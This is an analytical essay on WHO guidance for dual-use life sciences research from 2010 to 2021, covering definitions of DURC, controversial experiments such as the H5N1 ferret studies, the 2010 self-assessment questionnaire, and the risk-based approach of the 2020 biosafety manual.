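# WHO guidance on dual-use life sciences research, 2010 to 2021

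## What dual-use research is and why WHO took it up

Dual-use research in the life sciences is legitimate research that produces knowledge or technologies someone could use to cause harm. For example, a study of why one strain of influenza kills more people than another may help both a vaccine maker and someone who wants a deadlier strain. Biologists have traditionally published their discoveries, whereas governments usually classify nuclear discoveries that are relevant to weapons.

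The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, addressed dual-use research in three documents between 2010 and 2021. *Responsible life sciences research for global health security* (the 2010 guidance) contains advice for governments, research institutions and laboratory managers on its risks. *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (the 2020 manual) is a handbook for safe work with biological agents, with a short section on dual-use research near its end. *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns* (the 2021 scan) presents the results of a horizon scan, a structured exercise in which experts propose, discuss and score emerging developments. WHO followed these documents with a global framework in 2022, and an advisory group that began meeting in 2024 has built on them.

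### Biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and biorisk

Biosafety means the practices that prevent unintended exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, such as handling a culture inside a ventilated cabinet to avoid breathing in infectious droplets. Laboratory biosecurity means the measures that prevent the theft, loss, misuse or intentional release of biological materials held in laboratories, such as keeping an inventory that would reveal a missing vial.

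Biorisk is the likelihood and consequences of a harmful biological event, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. An institute assesses biorisk when it estimates how likely its stored viruses are to cause an outbreak and how many people that outbreak would harm, and it has to consider both spills and thefts. For this reason, *Life science research and global health security* (Cosivi and Tuerlings, 2019), a set of WHO slides from 2007 that was posted later, shows natural infection, accidental release and deliberate use in a single diagram.

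Cabinets and inventories do little to control the spread of knowledge. In its 2020 manual, WHO extended biosecurity to the equipment, skills and data that go with biological materials, but a laboratory cannot control a paper once it is published. Research that is dangerous because of the knowledge it produces therefore needed its own definition, and WHO has used more than one.

### Competing definitions

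| Document | Term | What brings research under the term | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Dual-use life sciences research | Someone may appropriate its knowledge or technologies for illegitimate ends | Work that was illegitimate from the start; harm that nobody intends |
| 2020 manual, section 8.9 | Dual-use research of concern (DURC) | Someone could directly misapply its results to create a significant threat | Results that need much further work before they could do harm; lesser harms |
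| 2021 scan | Dual-use research of concern (DURC) | Its makers intend a benefit, but someone might misapply it to do harm | Work that aims at harm from the start |

The 2010 definition sets no threshold for how likely the misuse is, how many further steps it would take or how much damage it would do. That makes the definition hard to use as a filter because, as Millett (2017) observed in *Gaps in the International Governance of Dual-Use Research of Concern*, almost all modern biology has some potential for misuse, but only a subset is easy to misuse. A committee that had to review everything the definition covers would have little time for the dangerous research.

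To address that difficulty, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, proposed the narrow term in a 2007 report on the oversight of dual-use research. The board limited DURC to research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The 2020 manual also requires that the threat be significant. WHO knew the American proposal well in 2010, since an annex to its guidance covers the board's framework, but it kept the broad definition for the guidance itself.

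The introduction to the 2021 scan, posted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, applies the label dual-use research of concern (DURC) to life science research "intended for benefit but which might be misapplied to do harm". WHO had used nearly the same words in the glossary of its 2020 manual to define "dual use items", a broad class of materials, information and technologies. So within about a year WHO used the label DURC for two classes of very different size. The breadth does no damage in a horizon scan, since experts looking two decades ahead should not discard a development because its misuse would still take several steps. The label is a problem, though, because a biosafety committee that used the 2021 wording as its test for special oversight would have to give most of its institute's projects that oversight.

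Confusion over the terms has persisted. WHO's web page *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* uses both "dual-use research" and "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) for the same worrying work. When WHO brought journal publishers and editors together in September 2025, they still discussed differing definitions, among other difficulties, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. It is clearer to keep "dual-use research" for the broad class and DURC for the narrow one.

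### Mousepox, poliovirus and the 1918 influenza virus

The 2010 guidance reviews three experiments that had alarmed scientists and governments. In the talk *Responsible life science research for global health security* (2010), Tuerlings, who led the WHO project, gave the same three experiments as the background to the project's work.

In January 2001, Australian scientists announced that they had created an unusually lethal mousepox virus. They had been trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mice, a serious pest in Australia, but the altered virus killed the animals, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not affect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and according to Democracy Now!'s *Bio-Engineered Mouse Virus Takes US Closer to the Ultimate Accident Or Bioweapon*, this raised fears that someone would use the technology for biological warfare. Seamark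 (2001), writing from the researchers' side in *Cutting edge*, said that they had made the disease more virulent by accident and had gone public knowing that it would cause a furore. BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001) reported a more sceptical view, that a lethal virus was no surprise given what immunologists already knew, and that nobody could say when bioengineering would become an efficient way to develop weapons.

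The poliovirus case followed in 2002, when Cello, Paul and Wimmer reported in *Science* that they had made infectious poliovirus by chemical synthesis, without a natural virus as a template. Until then, governments could hope to keep a virus from people who might misuse it by guarding the places that stored it. The result weakened that hope during a worldwide campaign to eradicate polio, because it showed that someone could recreate a virus even after it had disappeared from nature and from every laboratory freezer.

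In 2005, papers in *Science* and *Nature* described the genome and reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. The reconstructed virus was far more lethal to mice than ordinary human strains, and the work helped explain why the pandemic had been so severe. It also brought back a virus long absent from the world, which could now escape or be stolen.

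All three experiments meet the broad definition, as does a great deal of biology that has raised little concern. The 1918 virus experiment also clearly meets the narrow definition, because its product is a human pathogen that caused a pandemic. The poliovirus and mousepox experiments are harder to classify. Vaccination protects most people against polio, and mousepox is harmless to humans, so much of the alarm in both cases concerned what others might do with a different virus. Whether that counts as "direct" misapplication depends on how strictly one reads the word. The 2021 scan, which uses looser wording, lists both as DURC.

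Mousepox is also hard to fit to the American board's condition that the dangerous result can be reasonably expected. A reviewer reading the proposal would have had no reason for concern if the result was a true surprise, but a competent immunologist on the committee might have foreseen it if the sceptics of 2001 were right. The value of reviewing experiments before they start depends on whether such results can be foreseen. Since that is hard to settle in advance for any given project, it is sensible to review the work again when results come in.

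WHO classed the mousepox result as an "accident", but the result does not meet the definition in WHO's 2020 manual. The manual's glossary defines an accident as an inadvertent occurrence that results in actual harm, such as infection, injury or contamination of the environment, and the finding itself infected nobody and contaminated nothing.

This use of "accident" fits the aim of the WHO project, which Cosivi and Tuerlings described as guidance on the accidental or potential misuse of the outputs of research. They counted unexpected products, skills and tacit knowledge among those outputs. The mousepox team's accident was to learn something it had not set out to learn. WHO already had a biosafety manual for accidents in handling agents, such as spills, needle injuries and escapes. A second reason to include unexpected discoveries was that the 2010 definition of dual-use research depends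 on illegitimate ends, and the mousepox researchers had none. Without a category for surprises, the guidance would have covered their result only once someone else thought of abusing it. The drawback is that "accident" means different things in two WHO documents, and a laboratory manager who reads about "risks posed by accidents" in the 2010 guidance could easily think it means spills.

### How the subject reached WHO

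The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States made bioterrorism a practical matter for health ministries. WHO's policy on it goes back to World Health Assembly resolution WHA55.16, *Global public health response to natural occurrence, accidental release or deliberate use* (2002). The Assembly, where member states set WHO's policy, urged those states to have national plans for disease surveillance, share data quickly and treat any deliberate use of biological or chemical agents as a threat to global public health. It held that strengthening surveillance and response for natural and accidental disease is one of the most effective ways to prepare for deliberate disease.

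The Assembly's claim is sensible. The doctor who notices an unusual cluster of fevers and the laboratory that identifies the cause do the same work whether the source is an animal or an attacker, and in the first days nobody may know which it is. A poor country that cannot afford a separate defence against bioterrorism gets some protection from a system it needs every week anyway. But the Assembly gave no evidence in the resolution for ranking the method so high. The claim is also about coping with an outbreak and has no bearing on whether a scientist should carry out or publish a given experiment. The resolution contains nothing about research.

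A description of WHO's own project, kept online by the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), goes further and gives the member states' policy as strengthening public health infrastructure "and research" for naturally occurring diseases. Better surveillance creates little knowledge that anyone could misuse, but more research on pathogens creates some, along with more laboratories that hold them. The argument that one investment serves both purposes is therefore weaker for research than for surveillance, and it holds only if there are safeguards on the research.

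Others were already pressing for such safeguards. A WHO report on genomics and health, also from 2002, called on biomedical researchers to do much more to control the misuse of their field for biological warfare. In the United States, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink produced *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report. The committee proposed special review for seven types of experiment, including those that would make an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine ineffective. The mousepox result involved both. According to the Online Ethics Center, the reviews were to be done by the Institutional Biosafety Committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA work at some 400 American institutions. The committee also wanted a national board of experts, which the government set up in 2005 as the NSABB. Because American rules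 would not cover the same experiments in other countries, the committee also called for international measures, with a role for WHO.

WHO had by then begun its project on life science research and global health security, whose first phase ended in 2005 with a background paper that mapped the issues. A scientific working group met in 2006 and, as Cosivi and Tuerlings reported, named five areas for action: education and training; preparedness for a major outbreak; risk assessment methods; engagement of everyone with a stake in the life sciences, and guidelines for oversight; and capacity building in countries. Preparedness and capacity building would help a health ministry even if it never encountered a dual-use experiment, so the group was still following the Assembly's reasoning of 2002.

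An online consultation followed in June 2007, and WHO held a meeting in Bangkok from 10 to 12 December. WHO's *Research Policy and Management of Risks in Life Sciences Research* (2008) lists the participants as officials from public health authorities, national institutes and national laboratories, from countries that WHO had chosen with its regional offices for South-East Asia and the Western Pacific. Scientists, ethicists and experts in research policy acted as facilitators. Slides from the time show what WHO thought these health officials needed. Cosivi and Tuerlings began with the benefits of research and the "10/90 gap", the complaint that only about a tenth of the world's spending on health research goes to the problems of nine-tenths of its people. For many member states the pressing problem was too little research, and few would have adopted guidance that only restricted it. The same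 slides group possible measures under ethics, research policy, and laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, which became the three pillars of the 2010 guidance.

None of this gave WHO power over laboratories. Its member states can adopt binding rules through it, as they did with the International Health Regulations on outbreaks, but the 2010 guidance, the 2020 manual and the 2021 scan are advice. Governments may adopt, adapt or ignore them, and they give WHO no authority to inspect laboratories or penalise anyone for ignoring them. CISSM's copy of the project description presents WHO as one of many bodies that could raise awareness, with a public health perspective as its contribution. The Assembly has also made requests rather than imposed rules. It urged member states to act in 2002, and its resolution of 31 May 2024 on laboratory biological risks called on them to develop or update their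 national plans, according to the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA).

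## The 2010 guidance: research quality, ethics and laboratory safety

Two American foundations, Sloan and Ford, paid for WHO's *Responsible Life Sciences Research for Global Health Security* (2010). According to Tuerlings, WHO's programmes on ethics, research policy and laboratory biosafety produced it with their networks of outside experts. A guidelines review group met in Geneva in June 2009 to discuss it.

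WHO meant the guidance to inform its member states, but named health researchers, laboratory managers and research institutions as the primary audience. Much of the practical advice suits laboratory managers, who can change how their own laboratory works but cannot license laboratories or pass laws as a government can.

### The three pillars

WHO built the guidance on three pillars: research excellence, ethics, and biosafety with laboratory biosecurity.

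Under research excellence, WHO asks countries to strengthen their health research systems and asks institutions to do high-quality work. Quality is only an indirect safeguard, because very good scientists can also do risky work, such as reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. But an institute that plans, supervises and records its research knows what its staff are doing, and later checks cannot work without that knowledge. Better research also produces the vaccines and diagnostic tests that a country needs in any outbreak.

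The ethics pillar covers education, training, codes of conduct and review. Many institutions already have ethics committees, but these mostly protect the people who take part in a study. The victims of a misused result would be people outside the study, so a committee has to broaden its review to consider them.

Biosafety and laboratory biosecurity is the most concrete pillar. It asks institutions to prevent infections and to keep account of dangerous materials.

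WHO encouraged countries to use the committees and procedures they already had. This saves money, which matters to a health ministry with few specialists, but it leaves security questions to people chosen for other skills, such as judging whether a ventilated cabinet is adequate.

### The self-assessment questionnaire

The main tool in the guidance is a self-assessment questionnaire for institutions. Respondents answer statements grouped under the three pillars with "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or "don't know". Agreement points to a strength and disagreement to a weakness. "Don't know" points to missing information, since the measure may exist without the respondent having heard of it. The questionnaire has no pass mark. Tuerlings described the intended sequence as finding strengths and weaknesses, following up on them, and then sharing skills through training,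 a web platform and regional experts.

Item 2.8, in the ethics part, concerns whether researchers consider possible misuse at all stages of their work. Three people in a virus laboratory might answer it differently. The head might agree because the laboratory's grant applications include a paragraph on misuse. A postdoctoral researcher might disagree because nobody raised the subject again when the results came in, and a technician might not know. If the institute had only the head's answer, it would record a strength. All three answers together would show that the laboratory considers misuse only once, at the start, and leaves out its technical staff. The laboratory could easily fix this by putting the question on the agenda again when a result surprises someone and before a paper goes to a journal.

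The example also shows the tool's weakness, since the questionnaire records what people believe about their laboratory and nobody verifies the answers. A group that has never thought hard about misuse may sincerely agree with every statement.

WHO piloted the questionnaire at one institute, South Africa's National Institute of Communicable Diseases, in October 2009. Tuerlings's chart of the results covers more than 30 questions and has "undecided" where the published form has "don't know". The published wording is more useful because it identifies people who need information, whereas an undecided person may already know all the facts. One pilot can establish that staff are able to complete the form, but not that completing it makes research safer. The institute also probably has more biosafety expertise than a small university department.

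By June 2010 there was a proposal to use the tool nationally in Kenya. The Academy of Science of South Africa chose it for a study of a representative sample of the country's animal, plant and human health laboratories. A national sample can reveal patterns that a single laboratory's answers cannot, such as whether most laboratories lack the same training.

### The case for relying on scientists

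WHO starts from the premise that a culture of scientific integrity and excellence is the best protection against accidents and misuse. One good reason to think so is that the people working in the lab are the first to see a worrying result, and no inspector could watch every experiment.

However, a culture restrains only people who share it. Someone inside the laboratory who is determined to misuse the research can lie to colleagues, and someone outside can read the published paper. WHO's answer is that responsible research is one of several defences, so it need not stop everyone. In Tuerlings's slides it appears alongside laboratory biosecurity, disease surveillance and outbreak response. WHO's answer is fair, but it weakens the claim that culture is the "best" protection. Culture may well be the best protection against accidents, but locks and inventories probably do more against theft,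 and only outbreak response helps against an attacker who already has a virus. Too few cases of misuse are known to compare these defences statistically.

Scientists may also fail to recognise a danger. Many have never heard of dual-use research, and an immunologist has no special insight into what a hostile group wants or can do. WHO's remedy is to educate scientists and bring them into contact with other groups, including security specialists. *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (WHO, 2026) still lists limited awareness among researchers as one of the main difficulties. This makes researchers' own vigilance a weak basis for the whole system, though it does not prove that training fails, because many researchers may never have received any.

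Reviewers at the researcher's own institute can have conflicts of interest, since they may share grants, equipment and a reputation with the researcher. In an annex to the guidance, WHO describes a much stricter model from CISSM, the Maryland research centre, in which a national authority licenses people and facilities and independent peers review the research. Outside reviewers would have less to lose by objecting. But WHO offered the model as an option, so an institute with a conflict of interest can ignore it.

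WHO's next premise is that no single system suits all countries or laboratories. This is hard to dispute as a point about organisation, since a country with two laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens does not need the same bureaucracy as one with hundreds. But it does not follow that countries can do without a common minimum. Viruses and papers cross borders, and a country with careful rules gains little if the same experiment goes ahead unreviewed elsewhere. The questionnaire usefully gives all countries the same questions, but it sets no minimum for the answers. A country could find weaknesses under every pillar, do nothing about them, and still have used the guidance as WHO intended up to that point.

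The last premise is that controls should be proportionate to the risk and must not deter work on important pathogens. WHO was right to worry about deterrence, because if paperwork drives virologists towards easier subjects, the world gets fewer vaccines against the diseases that most need them. But proportionality requires some estimate of the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), a report for US lawmakers, acknowledges that no accepted method exists for estimating how likely a modified influenza virus is to cause a pandemic, or how likely research is to help prevent one. Two competent committees that both aim for proportionate controls can therefore choose very different ones.

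### Whether worrying research is rare

WHO supported its case for light controls with figures suggesting that few projects raise concern. Nature journals received 74,000 biology papers from 2004 to 2008. Editors sent 28 of them for dual-use review, about one in 2,600, and rejected none on those grounds. At a UK research funder, fewer than a dozen of 10,000 applications raised concern.

These counts depend on how many worrying papers the editors noticed. If they noticed half, the true number was 56. If they noticed one in twenty, it was 560, which is still less than 1% of the papers. So WHO's main point, that most biology does not need special review, holds even if the editors missed most of the worrying papers.

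Low counts are much weaker evidence about total risk, which depends on the damage each case could do as well as the number of cases. A single paper that helped someone start a pandemic would outweigh tens of thousands of harmless ones. It is also unclear why no papers were rejected. Perhaps all 28 were worth publishing, or perhaps reviewers were reluctant to block colleagues' finished work. Finding out would require an independent check, such as having a second panel with security expertise read a random sample of the papers the editors passed.

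The funder's figures have one advantage, because a funder sees a project before the work begins and can still change the design, whereas a journal sees it after the dangerous virus or method exists. The next major dispute became public at the journal stage.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that seldom infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two groups with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on modified H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people.

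*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) collects the official statements from the dispute. In December 2011 the NSABB, the US advisory board, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members were unanimous and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They judged the possible harm unusually large and greater than the benefit of full publication.

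WHO responded on 30 December that studies of H5N1 had to continue, but that work that could create more dangerous viruses should go ahead only after a review of its risks and benefits. It was also worried about the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which member states had adopted that year after difficult negotiations. Under the framework, countries where these viruses circulate share samples, and recipients share the resulting benefits. A country that had supplied viruses might reasonably object if foreign scientists withheld what they had learned from its samples.

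On 20 January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause in their research. WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including both lead researchers, journal editors, representatives of the funder and participants from countries where H5N1 was circulating. It asked them to set aside the wider debate and find practical ways to handle the two papers and the viruses.

The participants decided that the laboratories should keep the modified viruses where they were. They also extended the pause on research to make H5N1 more transmissible, and on further work with the modified viruses, until authorities had settled the safety conditions. Other H5N1 research was to continue. The participants preferred full publication of both papers, but only after a campaign to explain the work to the public and a review of biosafety and biosecurity.

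The group opposed withholding details mainly for practical reasons. No system existed for giving the missing information to health laboratories around the world while keeping it from everyone else, and the group saw no way to create one quickly. The methods were also familiar enough that a knowledgeable scientist could work out any details left out. Redaction would therefore have provided little security against experts, though it would also have hindered them less than advocates of openness feared. The stronger argument for publication was that surveillance teams could look for the reported mutations in wild viruses.

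UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) presented the decision on publication as a consensus. But CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, did not support full publication. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman told CIDRAP that the heavy presence of scientists and WHO's interest in protecting its virus-sharing agreement would tilt the group against restrictions. He also said that how much safety is enough is a question of values for society to answer.

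The conflict-of-interest objection has some force here. WHO needed people who understood the experiments, and many of them had a stake in the result. But Fauci's institute also had a stake, and he took the cautious side. Adding more people with no connection to influenza research, and letting them decide what level of risk was acceptable, would have been a better remedy than excluding such experts.

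The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, clarifications from the authors and new non-public information. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority thought that the information would not enable misuse in the near term, partly because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and transmissible through the air in ferrets. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be about as dangerous as its parent strain, and doubted that existing surveillance could detect a transmissible virus before it spread.

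The board moved close to WHO's position because it had become less worried about what the papers contained, whereas WHO's group had rejected redaction largely because it was unworkable. The board still wanted a secure way to share sensitive results in future. CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* reported that the full papers came out in May and June 2012.

The 2010 guidance could have helped earlier, because an institution that took item 2.8 seriously would have asked about misuse when it planned the experiments and again when the first virus spread between ferrets. The guidance also gave laboratories general advice on keeping such a virus secure. But it had no rule for deciding when the danger of a finished paper outweighs its value, and no way to settle who should decide. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that both groups had submitted their work to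 journals in other countries. Fouchier's Dutch research went to *Science* in the United States, and Kawaoka's American research went to *Nature* in Britain.

A more detailed rule might not have ended the argument. The US board had its own framework for weighing such papers, but its members still split 12 to 6. They disagreed about what the virus could do and how useful the data were, and no general framework can supply those facts.

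WHO's report on the February meeting does not mention the 2010 guidance. When WHO issued safety advice for this kind of research in July, it drew on the third edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, among other existing guidelines. That was reasonable for questions about containment, but it did not take the question of publication any further than the meeting had.

### National oversight after the dispute

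A US policy of 29 March 2012 required federal funding agencies to check the research they conducted or funded for projects that involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins and could produce any of seven effects, such as making an agent easier to transmit. If a project counted as dual-use research of concern, the agency had to assess its risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. If the plan did not reduce them enough, the agency could ask the researchers to withhold details from publication, classify the research or end its funding.

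This policy would have required review of the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage, which the 2010 guidance could only encourage. But it applied only to 15 listed agents, and mousepox was not one of them, so it would not have covered the 2001 experiment.

WHO had promised to review its 2010 guidance after two years. That review would have fallen in 2012, the year of the H5N1 dispute, but it is unclear whether it took place. WHO's next comprehensive guidance on the subject was the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022).

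By then few countries had followed the American example. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which covers 195 countries, found no national oversight of dual-use research in 94% of them. Its criteria were laws, responsible agencies and national assessments of such research. Because the index relies on public information, it may miss unpublished oversight. Many of the countries also have few laboratories that do this kind of work, and a national system may not be the most urgent use of their scarce money. The figure therefore does not show how much dangerous research escapes review, or what would have happened without WHO's guidance. But it is evidence against the hope that voluntary advice and self-assessment would lead most governments to build their own oversight. WHO's 2022 framework made oversight of dual-use research a separate pillar, as SCI's *WHO Framework sets out to mitigate risks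 and unlock benefits* reported.

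## The 2020 laboratory manual: one risk assessment for every technology

Between the 2010 guidance and the 2022 framework, WHO's main advice to laboratories was the fourth edition of its biosafety manual. WHO (2021) described the manual as a de facto global standard on which countries build their own rules when it announced the new edition. The core volume explains how to assess and control the risks of work with biological agents. Seven monographs add detail on risk assessment, programme management, safety cabinets, protective equipment, laboratory design, decontamination and waste, and preparedness for outbreaks. One of the core volume's nine sections covers security, and it ends with two paragraphs on dual-use research of concern (DURC).

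### From risk groups to risk assessment

Earlier editions sorted agents into four risk groups, from Group 1, which are unlikely to cause disease, to Group 4, which usually cause serious disease, spread readily and have no effective treatment. They also sorted laboratories into four biosafety levels. WHO says the risk also depends on what staff do with the agent and how competent they are, so many users were mistaken to assume that an agent in Group 3 always needed a level 3 laboratory. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus, for example, poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood.

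The fourth edition therefore takes a risk-based approach, in which a laboratory chooses safeguards from an assessment of the actual work and not from the name of the agent alone. Assessors estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how severe its consequences would be, then combine the two into a rating from very low to very high. The rating determines which of three tiers of safeguards the work needs:

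- Core requirements, such as good technique, training and safe waste disposal, apply to all work and are enough for most diagnostic laboratories.
- Heightened control measures deal with a specific hazard, such as a ventilated cabinet for a procedure that releases infectious droplets.
- Maximum containment measures are for work that could have catastrophic consequences, and very few laboratories in the world can provide them.

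WHO's examples show how much the procedure matters. Every row below except the last concerns the same kind of agent, which is airborne, infectious at low doses and treatable.

| Work | Initial risk | Safeguards | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on inactivated sputum | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Examining sputum under a microscope | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
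| Growing the agent on solid medium to test antibiotics | Medium | Heightened: respiratory protection | Low |
| Growing less than 50 ml to characterise strains | High | Heightened: safety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres for an airborne infection study in animals | High | Heightened: safety cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |
| Such work with a globally eradicated agent | Very high | Maximum containment | Medium |

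WHO used COVID-19 as an example. People can do a rapid test outside a laboratory. A PCR test, which copies the virus's genetic material until a machine can detect it, needs a laboratory but does not require growing the virus. Virus isolation involves growing live virus, so it calls for heightened measures. A rule based only on the name of the virus would require too many precautions for the rapid test or too few for virus isolation.

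WHO also suggested that even the best-designed laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". It had evidence for paying more attention to staff, because a review of recent laboratory infections had found that human factors, not failures of engineering controls, caused most of them.

The risk-based approach lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, provided it meets the requirements of national law. WHO warns against raising that threshold to avoid paying for safeguards, but a laboratory short of money has a motive to do so. Matching agents to biosafety levels was cruder, but an inspector could easily check whether a laboratory had done it.

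### A biosecurity assessment step by step

WHO uses the same five steps for security, but assessors consider who might take an agent as well as how it might escape. For example, a district laboratory that diagnoses anthrax in cattle and farm workers might keep 40 vials of the bacterium in a freezer.

1. Gather information. The staff record what is in the vials, where the freezer stands, who has a key and who is responsible for the cultures. They find that the freezer is in a corridor and that a repair contractor visits alone.
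2. Evaluate the risks. Visitors use the corridor, so unauthorised access is quite likely, and a deliberate release could kill people. The staff rate the risk as high.
3. Set a control strategy. The laboratory decides on a minimum standard: only people who work with the cultures may reach them, and staff must notice a missing vial within a week.
4. Select and introduce measures. The laboratory destroys 30 vials it does not need, moves the freezer to a locked room, starts a log and has someone escort the contractor.
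5. Review. Staff count the vials every week and hold a yearly drill in which one is missing. They repeat the assessment when people, equipment or procedures change.

Most of these measures cost little, and WHO expects that most laboratories can combine the exercise with their biosafety assessment.

The manual groups its main security controls under five headings. Inventory control means recording each agent's quantity, location, use and responsible person, along with every transfer and disposal. Information control means labelling sensitive information, such as research data, access codes and storage locations, and keeping it from unauthorised people. Personnel control covers checks before employment, security training and cancelling access when someone leaves. Physical security is layered, with the strongest protection around whatever would do the most damage if someone took it. For transport,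 laboratories should approve transfers in advance and use approved couriers, because more people can reach a package once it leaves a secure area.

These controls have limits. WHO acknowledges that many dangerous agents occur in nature, and that living agents are hard to count because they multiply and laboratories may hold tiny amounts. A correct count of vials therefore does not prove that nobody has taken a sample. Locks do not stop employees who have keys, so a laboratory also depends on its managers to judge whom to trust.

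### Emerging risks and dual-use research of concern

Section 8.8 of the manual covers emerging biological risks. Its examples include synthetic biology, gene editing, gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population over generations) and gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities). WHO advises laboratories to use a single framework for all technologies rather than focus on any one.

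Much of the rest of the section repeats the 2010 guidance almost word for word. WHO again holds that no single system will suit all countries or laboratories, and that a culture of integrity and excellence is the best protection against accidents and misuse. It kept both premises even though the H5N1 dispute had since shown that capable scientists can disagree sharply about whether a result is too dangerous to publish. The section omits the questionnaire, which was the most practical part of the 2010 guidance. An earlier section of the manual cites that guidance among sources of assessment templates and questionnaires, but this section does not cite it.

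In section 8.9, WHO defines DURC and asks laboratories to follow national guidelines when they choose security measures for it. It does not give a procedure for deciding whether an experiment is of concern, or say who should decide or what should happen to the results. National guidelines could fill these gaps, but the Global Health Security Index found national oversight of dual-use research in few countries, and WHO acknowledges in the manual's final section that some countries lack regulatory guidance even on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. WHO also warns against applying one country's classification of agents and work in another, so a laboratory without national guidelines cannot simply adopt another country's rules.

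### The argument over technology neutrality

WHO calls its approach technology-neutral, meaning that the same assessment applies whatever technique a laboratory uses. One advantage is that the approach does not go out of date, because assessors can still estimate likelihood and consequences for a technique that was unknown when WHO wrote the manual. A list of worrying techniques would have had to last a decade or more between editions, which WHO published in 1983, 1993, 2004 and 2020.

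Poorer laboratories benefit too. If every test on a dangerous agent required an expensive facility, a rural clinic might not test at all, even though a genetic test on an inactivated sample carries very little risk. Under the manual, the clinic can do that test with the core requirements. But someone still has to assess the risk, and a small clinic may have nobody trained to do it. WHO supplies templates, but an inexperienced assessor can fill one in and still overlook a danger.

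The main objection is that the security assessment starts from the agents a laboratory holds. Suppose a researcher at the same institute as the anthrax laboratory uses software to predict which mutations would help a virus escape a vaccine. The project involves no virus, so the assessors have no agents, storage locations or people with access to list, and no theft or release to evaluate. Yet the predictions could be more dangerous than the ten vials, because someone could copy them and send them anywhere.

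The manual's information controls cover part of this gap, since WHO counts research data as sensitive information. They would help the institute keep the predictions secret once someone had judged them dangerous, but would not help anyone make that judgement.

This problem comes from the starting point rather than from technology neutrality. Without referring to any technique, assessors could instead consider what a project would enable someone to do, such as make a virus spread more easily or a vaccine fail. The 2012 US policy listed such effects, though only for certain agents. Neutrality has its own weakness, because people who do not know what a new tool can do may not recognise its dangers. They need descriptions of particular technologies, which the 2021 scan provided.

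### The 2024 guidance and resolution

Readers of the manual had to turn to WHO's *Biorisk management* (2006) for detail on security. That guidance covered "valuable biological materials" and the people accountable for them, so it shared the manual's starting point. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) replaced it and gave more weight to knowledge. Its central term is "high-consequence research", which means well-meant work whose materials, technologies or findings could do serious harm. WHO treats DURC as another name for such research.

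To identify it, an institution answers three questions:

- Does the work plan to use or produce material with any of 11 listed characteristics, such as greater transmissibility or an ability to evade diagnosis?
- Could someone misuse the knowledge, technologies or products to cause harm?
- If released, could the agent, material or information pose a risk to people, animals, plants or the environment?

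If any answer is yes, the work may count as high-consequence and needs both a biosafety and a biosecurity assessment.

The question about misuse of knowledge would cover the vaccine-escape predictions that the manual's assessment does not. The list of characteristics would have covered the H5N1 experiments because it includes transmissibility. It might not have covered the mousepox experiment, because the question concerns what a project plans to use or produce, and the lethal virus was unexpected.

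The questions are too broad to separate the most dangerous research from ordinary work. Almost any agent that causes disease could pose a risk to people if it escaped, so a hospital that grows tuberculosis bacteria for diagnosis would have to answer yes. The 2010 definition of dual-use research had the same problem. The breadth matters less here because answering yes leads only to an assessment, which can be brief when the risk is low. But a committee still has to set its own threshold for picking out the few projects that need special oversight.

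WHO was clearer about who should review the work. An institutional biosafety committee reviews it first, and a national regulator provides a second tier of oversight. The second tier reduces the conflict of interest in local review, but only in countries that have a regulator. WHO also called for policies on what scientists should publish in full, in part or not at all. It left scientists, publishers, regulators and committees to write these policies, although the same question had split the US advisory board in 2012.

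The guidance also has a chapter on particular technologies, so WHO no longer relied on a neutral framework alone. The chapter helps explain why digital information needs protection. Desktop DNA synthesisers are becoming cheaper and face little or no regulation, which makes it easier to turn a sequence in a computer file into physical material. Outsiders could also gain access to stored data. The Microbiologist listed stronger cybersecurity among the updates, and Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments* cited a recent cyberattack on South Africa's laboratories as a sign that it was needed.

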